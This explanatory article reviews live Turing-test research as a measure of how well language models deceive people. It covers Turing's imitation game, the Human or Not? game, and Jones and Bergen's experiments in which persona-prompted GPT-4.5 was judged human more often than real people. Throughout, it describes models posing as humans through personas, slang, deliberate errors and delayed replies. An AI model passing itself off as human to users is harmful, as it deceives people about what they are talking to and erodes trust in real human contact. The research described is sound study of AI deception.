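# Live Turing tests as a measure of how well AI systems deceive people in conversation

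## What is a live Turing test, and why use it to measure deception?

In a live Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with partners they cannot see, some of them people and some computer programs, and then judges which are human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Since 2023 researchers have run the test with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When given a written character to play, some of these models pass for human about as often as real people do, and in some studies more often. Much of this work comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began it at the University of California San Diego and who value the test partly as a measure of deception.

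The interrogator asks the questions and gives the verdict. The witness (Turing's own word) is the hidden partner, either a human or a machine, and wins if the interrogator judges it human.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and may lie about, for example, the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Their answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

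Because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't see or hear the witnesses, but can raise nearly any subject. Witnesses can brag about their strength or charms, and nobody can demand a practical demonstration. Turing said in a 1952 BBC broadcast that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. One of his sample exchanges from 1950 may contain such a trick. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a slow and slightly wrong answer is what one would expect from a person adding by hand.

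Later in the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with around a billion bits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often taken this to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. In 2014, the program Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and some people claimed it had passed the Turing test.

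Turing's text doesn't support that reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* separates the test he proposed from his prediction about it, and treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as settings an experimenter can change. In 1952 he said success in a game with "no questions barred" was at least a hundred years off, so unless he had become much more pessimistic in two years, he had a harder standard in mind than the five-minute figure. He never specified how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scholars still disagree about the scoring. Some use the 70% figure, some require the machine to do better than chance, and others compare the interrogator's error rate with the error rate in the man-and-woman game. Recent experiments mostly compare results with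 chance, 50%, though what a result near 50% means depends on the design.

### Two partners or three

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and then judges whether it is human or AI. Suppose an interrogator, Dana, opens a chat window and asks what the witness had for lunch. The reply is "cold pasta, dont judge". After five minutes Dana decides that the witness is a person, but it is a language model. Suppose the experimenters run 100 games like this with the model and 100 with real people, and interrogators answer "human" in 45 of the model's games and 65 of the people's. The *pass rate* is the share of games in which interrogators judge a type of witness human, so it is 45% for the model and 65% for people. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because each verdict concerns only one witness, and both would be 100% if interrogators judged every witness human.

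In a three-party test, Dana has a split screen with a person on one side and the model on the other, and she knows there is one of each. She asks both the lunch question. The left-hand witness writes "cold pasta, dont judge", and the right-hand one writes "nothing yet, on shift til 3". At the end she has to pick one of them as the human. She picks the left, which is the model, so the model wins and the real person loses. If interrogators pick the model in 45 games out of 100, its *win rate* is 45%. *Interrogator accuracy*, the share of games in which they pick the real person, is the remaining 55%, because the model wins only when the human witness loses.

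Turing's 1950 game had three parties, but in the 1952 broadcast he described a two-party form, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. He worried that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, chose the two-party form because it doesn't require several people to be online at once.

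Jones and Bergen used three parties in their later experiments. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they argue that this form should be harder for the AI because the interrogator can compare it with a real person rather than with her idea of how people chat. She also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so a general tendency to suspect or trust people can't skew her verdict. The games run in a window that resembles an ordinary messaging app. The model's replies are delayed, with longer delays for longer messages, because an instant answer would reveal the machine even if its wording seemed human.

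### ELIZA as a check

Many of these experiments include ELIZA, a much older chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA uses rules instead of a language model. It finds keywords in what the user types and turns them into a stock reply in the style of a psychotherapist, so mentioning one's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family.

In a three-party test, an AI would win about 50% of the time if it imitated people perfectly, or if the interrogators were clicking at random. Experimenters include a weak opponent such as ELIZA to distinguish between these cases. If the same interrogators reliably pick the human over ELIZA, they are paying attention and the format gives them enough information to tell human from machine. In the 2026 paper's five-minute games, interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected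 from guessing.

ELIZA's score also measures how readily people attribute a mind to a simple program, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. A model that does no better than ELIZA may owe its score to that tendency alone. This check is slightly flawed, though, because Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed "too bad" to be a current AI. Part of its score therefore comes from reasoning about modern chatbots, not from carelessness.

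### From intelligence to deception

Turing proposed his test to replace the question "Can machines think?", and most of the argument about it since then has been over whether it is a good replacement. One old complaint is that the test is unfair because the machine has to deceive, while the human witness only has to be honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked "Are you a machine?"

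That result is a flaw in a test of intelligence, because the machine fails for a reason unrelated to its intelligence, but it is the correct result in a test of deception. The machine can win only if someone ends the conversation believing something false about it. Deception here means causing a person to hold a false belief, leaving aside whether it also requires intent. The experimenters know what each witness is, and the interrogator states her belief in her verdict, so they can count false beliefs directly instead of inferring them from other behaviour.

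Jones and Bergen call the test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people". They had already argued in 2023 that this ability was worth measuring regardless of what the test shows about intelligence, because systems that can pose as people could spread misinformation cheaply and erode trust in real human contact. The measure is not entirely direct, because the interrogator in a three-party test must choose which witness is human even when she has no idea, so some of the AI's wins will be guesses. The experimenters therefore also ask how confident she is.

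In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot argues on philosophical grounds that the game is an experiment on the interrogator, designed to find out whether the interrogator makes the right identification. She asks why Turing would hide the contestants and require the machine to deceive if he only wanted to examine its abilities, since he could have set it a list of cognitive tasks. She takes this as evidence that Turing thought intelligence lies partly in how observers respond to a thing. One can doubt that reading of Turing and still accept her description of the design. The design suits measuring deception because a lie succeeds only if someone believes it, so a measure of successful deception has to include the person being lied to.

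### Stories and conversations

Deceiving someone on purpose seems to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or expects, and to use that understanding. Psychologists have standard tests for this in children. In the best known, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The tester asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who says "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's false belief from what the child knows to be true.

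Language models do well on written versions of such tests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human level on false beliefs but struggled to recognise a faux pas. Researchers disagree about what the scores mean. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) want researchers to rule out simpler explanations first, such as learned associations, as people who study animal behaviour try to do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how criticism of the early claims led to a second generation of tests, with balanced questions that could not have been in the models' training data.

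Even a well-made story test doesn't show how a model handles a conversation, because the story and the correct answer are fixed. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, describe the model in such a test as a third-person observer. In a conversation, the model is a participant. At each turn it has to infer the other person's state of mind from everything said so far and choose a reply based on that inference. The researchers took four techniques that raise scores on story tests and tried them in live use with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement in tasks such as maths, coding and document editing, but GPT-4o did improve in counselling and emotional support.

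A model can also make the inference and then fail to act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict a partner "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to one "functional". They had models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored one point and a loss minus one, so perfect play would earn one point a round and random play would average zero. Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it fell 0.97 points a round short of perfect play, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05.

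These were weak models by current standards, and newer ones have narrowed the gap. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test, so that the model has to *produce* true or false beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to act than when it only had to answer questions, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. Still, the characters in this world go where the model sends them, believe what they see, and never become suspicious or ask questions.

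A Turing-test interrogator knows that she may be talking to a machine, and she can press on a suspicious answer, change the subject or type nonsense to see what happens. That makes the live test a much harder trial of deception than any story-based test. But the live test gives less clear evidence about theory of mind, because it produces only a verdict, with no record of what the model had worked out about the interrogator. Jones and Bergen say that a witness wins by fitting the interrogator's "internal model" of what humans are like, and there is more than one way to do that. For example, in rock, paper, scissors, a program that always plays paper will beat an opponent who always plays rock, without working out anything about the opponent.

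A language model might win a live Turing test in at least two ways. Experimenters usually supply a persona prompt, written instructions that give the model a character and a style of writing, and that character may happen to suit what most interrogators expect of a human. Or the model may work out what a particular interrogator expects from her questions and adjust as it goes. The win rate could be the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the model tracks the interrogator's expectations.

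## What did the two-party tests of 2023 and 2024 find?

In the spring of 2023, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a Turing-style guessing game on the web that anyone could play without registering. Within a month, more than 1.5 million people had played it, in over ten million conversations. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reported that players guessed correctly whether their partner was a person or a bot in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was a person and 60% of the time when it was a bot, so bots passed as human 40% of the time.

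Each chat lasted only two minutes. Players took turns, with 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so each side usually sent four or five. The designers built the bots with the aim of keeping people coming back. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and each had a persona. One was a 41-year-old vet in Honolulu, with the local news and weather in its prompt. Another was Moses, who tried to recruit the other player for the journey to the promised land. The 60% is an average over all these personas, so it doesn't show how well any particular model or the best bot did.

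Jannai and colleagues noted that 68% is just under the 70% in Turing's prediction, though they conceded that Turing had imagined five minutes of questioning. Another problem with the comparison is that the 68% includes guesses about real people. It is closer to the 73% for people than to the 60% for bots, so players must have met people more often. With more bots, the overall figure would have been lower even if players had judged just as well.

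Both players in this game asked questions, answered them and made a guess. Jones and Bergen pointed out that people therefore spent part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human. They also objected that the game had no baseline, such as ELIZA, to show whether players were paying attention. The gap between 73% and 40% means that not everyone was guessing at random, but it doesn't show how many of the bots' wins came from players' carelessness.

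Some players made the test harder by pretending to be bots. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in people's messages. Partners still recognised 75.3% of the players who used such phrases as human, slightly more than the average. The people whom partners most often mistook for bots reused replies that bots had sent them in earlier games.

### One model, many prompts

Jones and Bergen built their own public test on a website, turingtest.live, which assigned one player to ask the questions and the other to be the witness. Games could last up to five minutes, with messages of up to 300 characters, but the average game took three and a quarter minutes and nine messages. The site also hid some clues that a witness was an AI. For example, it made players wait as long for an AI as recent players had waited for a human.

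The researchers created 45 AI witnesses, each with a random code name. Each witness combined a model (usually GPT-4, sometimes the older GPT-3.5), a prompt, and a temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The table shows the pass rates of some witnesses, with the number of games in brackets. The last column covers only each interrogator's first game.

| Witness | Pass rate, all games | Pass rate, first games |
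|---|---|---|
| People | 66% (793) | 63% (308) |
| GPT-4, "Dragon" | 49.7% (855) | 51% (709) |
| GPT-4, "Sierra" | 39% (90) | 38% (37) |
| GPT-4, "Quebec" | 35% (92) | 31% (36) |
| GPT-4, "November" | 31% (446) | 43% (87) |
| GPT-4, prompt from *Human or Not?* | 21% (43) | 32% (22) |
| GPT-4, "India" | 6% (18) | 11% (9) |
| GPT-3.5, "November" (its best) | 20% (79) | 26% (19) |
| ELIZA | 22% (171) | 15% (39) |

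GPT-4's score ranged from 6% to 49.7%, depending mostly on its prompt. With several prompts it did no better than ELIZA. One was a prompt that AI21 had published from its own game, but it was used in only 43 games, too few to say much about how it compares with ELIZA.

Some of the spread comes from how the software chose witnesses. Before each game with an AI, it drew a random number for every AI witness, based on that witness's wins and losses so far and on how confident the interrogators had been. The witness with the highest number played. The number for a witness with 40 wins in 100 games would nearly always be close to 0.4, while the number for one with a single win in three games could be almost anything, so that witness would still play occasionally. As the games went on, the software used the successful prompts more and more often and the unsuccessful ones hardly at all.

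This is an efficient way to find a good prompt, but it gives imprecise estimates for bad ones. India won one of its 18 games, so its 6% pass rate is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter. A prompt that lost its first few games through bad luck would rarely be used enough afterwards for its pass rate to recover. Dragon's pass rate is much more precise because it comes from 855 games, which gives a margin of error of three or four percentage points either way.

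Dragon also faced less experienced interrogators, and interrogators in this study became more accurate with practice. First-time interrogators played 709 of Dragon's 855 games, compared with 87 of November's 446. Dragon led November by 19 points across all games but by only eight among first-time interrogators, and November had so few of those games that the smaller gap could be chance. The prompt clearly mattered, since Dragon also beat Quebec by 20 points among first-time interrogators, but its effect was smaller than the range from 6% to 49.7% suggests.

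The researchers also could not easily predict which changes to a prompt would help. Lightly editing the Sierra prompt to make Dragon helped, but similar edits to other prompts had no such benefit. When they lowered Dragon's temperature from 1 to 0.7, its pass rate fell to 30% across 80 games, while the same change to another prompt made almost no difference.

Jones and Bergen's headline result changed as they tried more prompts. In the October 2023 version of their paper, which covered 25 AI witnesses and 1,405 games, the best witness, Sierra, had a pass rate of 41%. In the revised version of April 2024, a prompt called Dragon brought GPT-4 to about 50%. They thought it very likely that much better prompts existed. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

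### The games they removed

Participants completed 6,845 games, but Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of them, nearly a third, because the interrogator had faced an AI in all of the previous three games. These runs occurred because the website often had only one person on it, and the software supplied an AI if no human partner turned up within about 45 seconds. Users told the researchers that they had begun to assume the next witness would be a machine too. The researchers also dropped 11 games in which the interrogator knew the witness personally, which left 4,730.

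The removal makes sense, because an interrogator who has already decided on the answer isn't testing anything. It probably raised the pass rates of both people and machines, since it excluded the most suspicious interrogators. But it didn't fully solve the problem, because only 793 of the remaining games (17%) had a human witness, so an interrogator who always answered "AI" would have been right in 83% of games. Jones and Bergen noticed a general lean towards "AI" verdicts and suggested that people may have assumed few others were online or strongly disliked the idea of being fooled.

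The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and some of the human witnesses posed as AIs for fun. This could have lowered the human pass rate, and it could have raised the machines' pass rate once interrogators came to expect such jokes. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. Dragon's pass rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but real people passed significantly more often.

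### The controlled experiment

Jones and Bergen (2024) preregistered the next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, by recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About 100 acted as human witnesses. The rest were interrogators, whom the software randomly assigned to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person, with roughly 100 games for each. Everyone played only once, so nobody could grow suspicious after talking to several machines. The researchers also excluded 32 people who had used the website before.

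GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both got a lightly updated version of Dragon's prompt. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

The main one of Jones and Bergen's five predictions was that interrogators would do no better than chance at identifying GPT-4. They had decided in advance that this result would count only if the interrogators assigned to ELIZA did better than chance. Both conditions held. GPT-4's true pass rate probably lay between 44% and 63%, and ELIZA's between 15% and 31%. The interrogators who took GPT-4 for a human had an average confidence of 73 out of 100, so they weren't simply guessing, although people can be confident for bad reasons.

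Two more predictions came true: GPT-4 passed more often than ELIZA, and people passed more often than GPT-4. The second result is in tension with the paper's title, because it means that a verdict of "human" still identified people better than chance. The title's claim is based on comparing GPT-4's pass rate with 50% rather than with people's pass rate.

The other two predictions failed. Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, and GPT-4 did not significantly outperform GPT-3.5. With about 100 games for each model, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of ten percentage points, so the two models may not have been equal. Still, the result is surprising because GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 in the earlier study with every prompt that both used. In that study, GPT-3.5 had a pass rate of only 14% in 28 games with Dragon's prompt, and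 its rise to 50% is too large to put down to chance.

GPT-3.5's pass rate more likely rose because the model had changed than because the paid participants in 2024 were easier to fool than the earlier volunteers. The 2024 experiment used a release from January of that year, and the earlier games were probably against an older one. If the new interrogators had been easier to fool, the other pass rates should have risen too, but they hardly changed: ELIZA scored 22% in both studies, people went from 66% to 67%, and GPT-4 went from 49.7% to 54%. Whatever the cause, with a good prompt GPT-3.5 passed about as often in 2024 as GPT-4, a stronger model, while the same prompt had helped it little in 2023. A suitable character can evidently make up for some lack of ability, but only if the model is good enough to play it.

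### Students and a newer model

Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the study in conference proceedings under the same title, adding a replication with undergraduates. With the same prompt, the newer model GPT-4o had a pass rate of 77%, compared with 71% for the human witnesses. This was the first time in this series of studies that a model had scored higher than people.

*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, describes a test in which 111 students played 616 games for course credit, 395 with AI witnesses and 221 with human ones. Unlike the Prolific participants, the students played several rounds, and they could be interrogators in one round and witnesses in the next. Most of the AI witnesses were GPT-4o with one of nine prompts, and ELIZA was again the weak opponent. The software assigned four of the AI witnesses, including ELIZA and GPT-4o with Dragon's prompt, to more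 games than the others.

The results are better evidence that GPT-4o did as well as people than that it did better. No student met the same AI witness twice, so GPT-4o's 77% comes from at most 111 games, and even with that many, a six-point lead over people could easily arise by chance.

The rise from GPT-4's 54% is also hard to interpret because both the model and the interrogators changed. The interrogators were now students, judging fellow students and a model playing a laid-back young person. That character may have seemed more natural to them than to the Prolific participants, whose average age was 35. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed the students to question the original GPT-4 as well.

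The 77% also comes from a single prompt. Across all the AI witnesses, the students were right 60% of the time, so the average AI pass rate was 40%. *Human or Not?* found the same rate with older models and chats less than half as long. The match is probably a coincidence, since these averages depend on how many weak witnesses the researchers include. Readers can't interpret a single percentage for "AI" in a two-party test without knowing which prompts went into it.

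Some critics think scores this high show a fault in the test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises both the AI21 game and Jones and Bergen's work, and dismisses passes by specially prompted models as success in "a very simple version of the Turing test". It also holds that a machine should never outperform humans, so even a perfect one should score no more than 50%. That limit makes sense when an interrogator chooses between a person and a machine, but in a two-party test a perfect imitator would pass as often as people do, which was 67% of the time in the Prolific experiment and 71% among the students.

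The objection to outperforming humans is stronger. A machine that passed more often than real people would fit interrogators' idea of a person better than they do, but it would not be a better copy of a person, because nothing resembles people more closely than people themselves. Although that would be an error in a test of imitation, it is a success in a test of deception, because a deceiver only has to fit the victim's beliefs.

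The claims for the study became more modest in the published version. In 2024, Jones and Bergen wrote that they had the first robust demonstration of an artificial system passing an interactive two-party test. In 2025, Jones and colleagues added "on some interpretations" to the start of that sentence, even though the new model did better than the old one.

### Judging against an imagined person

In a two-party test, the interrogator can compare the witness only with her own idea of how a person would chat. Two games from the 2024 experiment show how unreliable this can be. In one, GPT-4 was slow to answer, and the interrogator decided with 100% confidence that it was a human who had needed time to look up Addis Ababa. In the other, an equally confident interrogator judged a real person to be an AI, for reasons that included slow replies and the witness's refusal to say where they grew up.

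In the 2023 study, more confident interrogators were more often right about AI witnesses, but not about human ones. In 2024, more confident verdicts on human witnesses were, if anything, less accurate. Jones and Bergen expect that as AI improves, real people will find it harder to convince interrogators that they are human, because interrogators who think machines are more capable will treat a fluent, sensible reply as weaker evidence of a human.

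The other difficulty is that interrogators can say "human" or "AI" as often as they like. Suppose that trusting interrogators give a model a pass rate of 65% and people 80%, while suspicious ones give the model 40% and people 55%. The gap is 15 points in both groups, so neither group is obviously better at telling the model from people. Yet the model beats 50% only with the trusting group.

Something like this could have affected the 2024 result. Only a quarter of the interrogators had a human witness, but interrogators as a whole answered "human" in about 48% of games. The instructions told them that they would meet either a human or an AI, at random, which many probably took to mean even odds. Had they known that three witnesses in four were machines, they would probably have said "human" less often, and GPT-4's pass rate might have fallen below 50% even with the same conversations. On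 the 2023 website, where people could learn from experience that most witnesses were machines, they leaned towards answering "AI".

The human pass rate gives some protection against this, since a general shift towards trust or suspicion should move it too. It was fairly steady across the four studies, between 66% and 73%. But such a shift may not affect every witness equally. A suspicious interrogator may still believe a very convincing person and change her mind only about the doubtful cases. Convenience aside, Jones and Bergen accepted these problems in 2024 because the model's score in a test with only one witness doesn't depend on how human another player seems. When the interrogator compares the model with a real person, the model can win because that person is dull or uncooperative.

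## What did the three-party tests find?

The first language models to compete directly with a real person did badly. In 2025, Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported on ten three-party games with ChatGPT-4, each with a different interrogator. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, the players chatted on WhatsApp for about seven minutes, and nine of the ten interrogators identified the machine. They said afterwards that they could tell because it had answered more intelligently than the person.

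Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test and that nobody had run even a minimally serious version of the test before. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both conclusions. He considers the criteria for a serious test too rigid, and ten games with a single prompt too little evidence of failure. Interrogators who were only guessing would get nine or more of the ten games right about 1% of the time, so these interrogators were probably doing better than guessing. But the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the two-party tests had already shown that a different prompt can change a model's score substantially.

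### An experiment on Turing's terms

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report a larger and more careful experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as literally as possible because they believe nobody can otherwise say that a machine has passed his test.

The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. After practising on a dummy chatbot, the interrogator questioned both for as long as they liked, then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The labels were correct in 36 of 37 games.

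Turing's standard for the machine was how often interrogators go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman, so the researchers also ran that game. Interrogators identified the woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is no better than guessing. The men therefore succeeded in 21 games, while GPT-4-Turbo succeeded in one.

The man-and-woman game is a useful comparison because it shows how well people deceive when they also have to lie. The Canterbury men show that people can often lie successfully in a typed conversation, even when the interrogator has unlimited time. GPT-4-Turbo failed at a kind of task that people managed more than half the time.

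Temtsin and colleagues think time limits may explain why machines did better in other researchers' tests. Only four of their own 74 games ended within five minutes. The games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, and the man-and-woman games lasted 24. In a five-minute three-party test, interrogators have to divide their time between two witnesses, and a chatbot can use it up with long answers. Temtsin and colleagues recommend setting aside about 44 minutes for each game.

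In their own experiment, though, interrogators were neither more nor less accurate in longer games. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation that time matters, because the interrogators chose when to stop. Someone who recognised the machine quickly could finish early, while someone who was unsure could continue. Interrogators also made only one mistake in the GPT-4-Turbo games, so those games could show almost nothing about whether length affected accuracy.

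*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* makes a similar case against easy tests. It compares the same models in two set-ups. In the simple test, a participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the "enhanced" test, the participant had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. Participants had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and they could double their pay from $0.50 to $1 by identifying the two partners. The human witness could earn the same bonus, so both people had a reason to cooperate. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one.

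This is good evidence that a model's success depends on the test as well as on the model. But it doesn't show which part of the harder test made the difference, because the experimenters changed the length, the format, the quiz and the payment at once.

The prompt may also have hurt GPT-4-Turbo in Canterbury. Its instructions were to be a student at the university and choose a name and personality, but also to write in formal language, seldom ask questions and make frequent grammatical errors. Another instruction was to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the software delayed the messages, their speed alone could have revealed that GPT-4-Turbo was a machine.

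### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results in March 2025 and published them in May 2026, together with a new 15-minute experiment. They had first tried seven language models and five prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B performed best, both with a prompt that described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

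The researchers ran the experiment first with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and then with 158 paid workers from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness, in random order. The interrogator and the human witness in each round therefore came from the same group.

Every interrogator met four AI witnesses, one per round. Two were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, both with the persona prompt. The third was one of those two models with a no-persona prompt, and the fourth was a weaker system, either ELIZA or GPT-4o with the no-persona prompt.

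In each round, the interrogator had up to five minutes to question a person and an AI on a split screen. A typical conversation with either one had eight messages, about four in each direction. The interrogator then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human, with the number of games in brackets.

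| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in almost three games out of four. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators did notice a difference between the witnesses but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

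LLaMa's overall figure of 56% is harder to interpret because it combines two different results. Prolific workers picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, while students picked it slightly less often. The students were better at recognising each of the six AI witnesses, possibly because they had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about life on campus.

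*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, which appeared soon after the preprint, raises several objections to this design. Playing both roles might confuse people, and an interrogator who recognises one model may look for the same signs in the next one and not find them. The experiment had no quiz to check that participants understood the rules and no bonus for correct answers. Interrogators also failed to recognise ELIZA in about a quarter of its games, and they became less accurate as the rounds went on, although one might expect practice to help.

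These complaints about how carefully people played are reasonable, but they don't explain GPT-4.5's result, because inattentive interrogators can raise a weak model's win rate towards 50% but not beyond it. They apply better to LLaMa, since careless interrogators could have helped bring its win rate among students close to 50%. The lack of improvement is less strange than it seems, because Jones and Bergen didn't tell participants after each round whether they had been right. Some of ELIZA's wins came from interrogators who thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

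### The effect of the persona prompt

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. GPT-4.5's win rate was then not statistically significantly higher than ELIZA's in either group.

The no-persona prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions that human participants received, a description of the chat window, recent news and, for the games with students, a list of current psychology courses. Although the prompt gave the model a goal and facts that would help it to lie, the model usually lost without a character to play.

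In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego article about the study, Bergen says that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The results broadly fit that description, but among Prolific workers the two models still won 42% and 47% of their games without the persona, neither significantly below 50%. Each rate comes from only about 70 games, so the models may have been somewhat worse than people without the experiment detecting it.

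GPT-4o's 21% win rate is weak evidence of how well it can pass as human, because it never received the persona prompt in this experiment. When it played a character in the two-party test with students, its pass rate was 77%. The fair comparison is with GPT-4.5 under the same no-persona instructions, which won 36% of its games.

One can object that a model deserves little credit for a lie if people had to tell it how to behave. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model without any would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This answer is enough if the aim is to measure the danger to the person being deceived, because anyone who wanted to deceive people with a model could write a prompt too. But Jones calls the test "a game about lying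 for the models", and people had already written part of the lie in the prompt, so it remains unclear how much of the deception was the model's own work.

The human witnesses had to persuade the interrogator as themselves, with no advice on what sort of person would seem most human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Nobody tested this, so the 73% is GPT-4.5's result when it played a well-chosen character against people who were being themselves.

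### Fifteen minutes

To test whether the models had won only because the games were short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. A typical conversation with each witness ran to 22 messages, up from eight. GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa with the same prompt won 56% of 151, and ELIZA won 17% of 95.

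The second experiment gave interrogators ten more minutes but also used a different model, so the difference between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% doesn't show that the extra time helped them recognise the machine. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and the researchers used GPT-5 as the closest replacement. A newer model isn't necessarily a better impostor, especially with a prompt that the researchers had chosen because it worked well with older ones.

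The participants differed too. The 73% includes the students, while everyone in the longer experiment came from Prolific, where GPT-4.5 had won 76%. The new participants also played four rounds each instead of eight. The researchers would have had to randomly assign people to short or long games against the same model to isolate the effect of time.

LLaMa and ELIZA allow a slightly better comparison, because both experiments tested them. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be due to chance, but the two together suggest that interrogators may do somewhat better with more time. The second group of participants may also just have been more careful.

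Evidence within each experiment on whether longer conversations help interrogators is also mixed. In the five-minute study, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games but less accurate against ELIZA. In the 15-minute study, interrogators who exchanged more messages did no better. Any benefit from extra time was too small for interrogators to reliably identify the human within 15 minutes.

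### Why did the Canterbury test turn out so differently?

Temtsin and colleagues note that the models won by a smaller margin in the 15-minute games, and ask whether they would still win with no time limit. That question remains open for much longer conversations, but time can't explain most of the difference between the two sets of results. The Canterbury games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, almost the same as Jones and Bergen's longer games. Interrogators identified the human in 97% of those Canterbury games, compared with 41% of the games against GPT-5.

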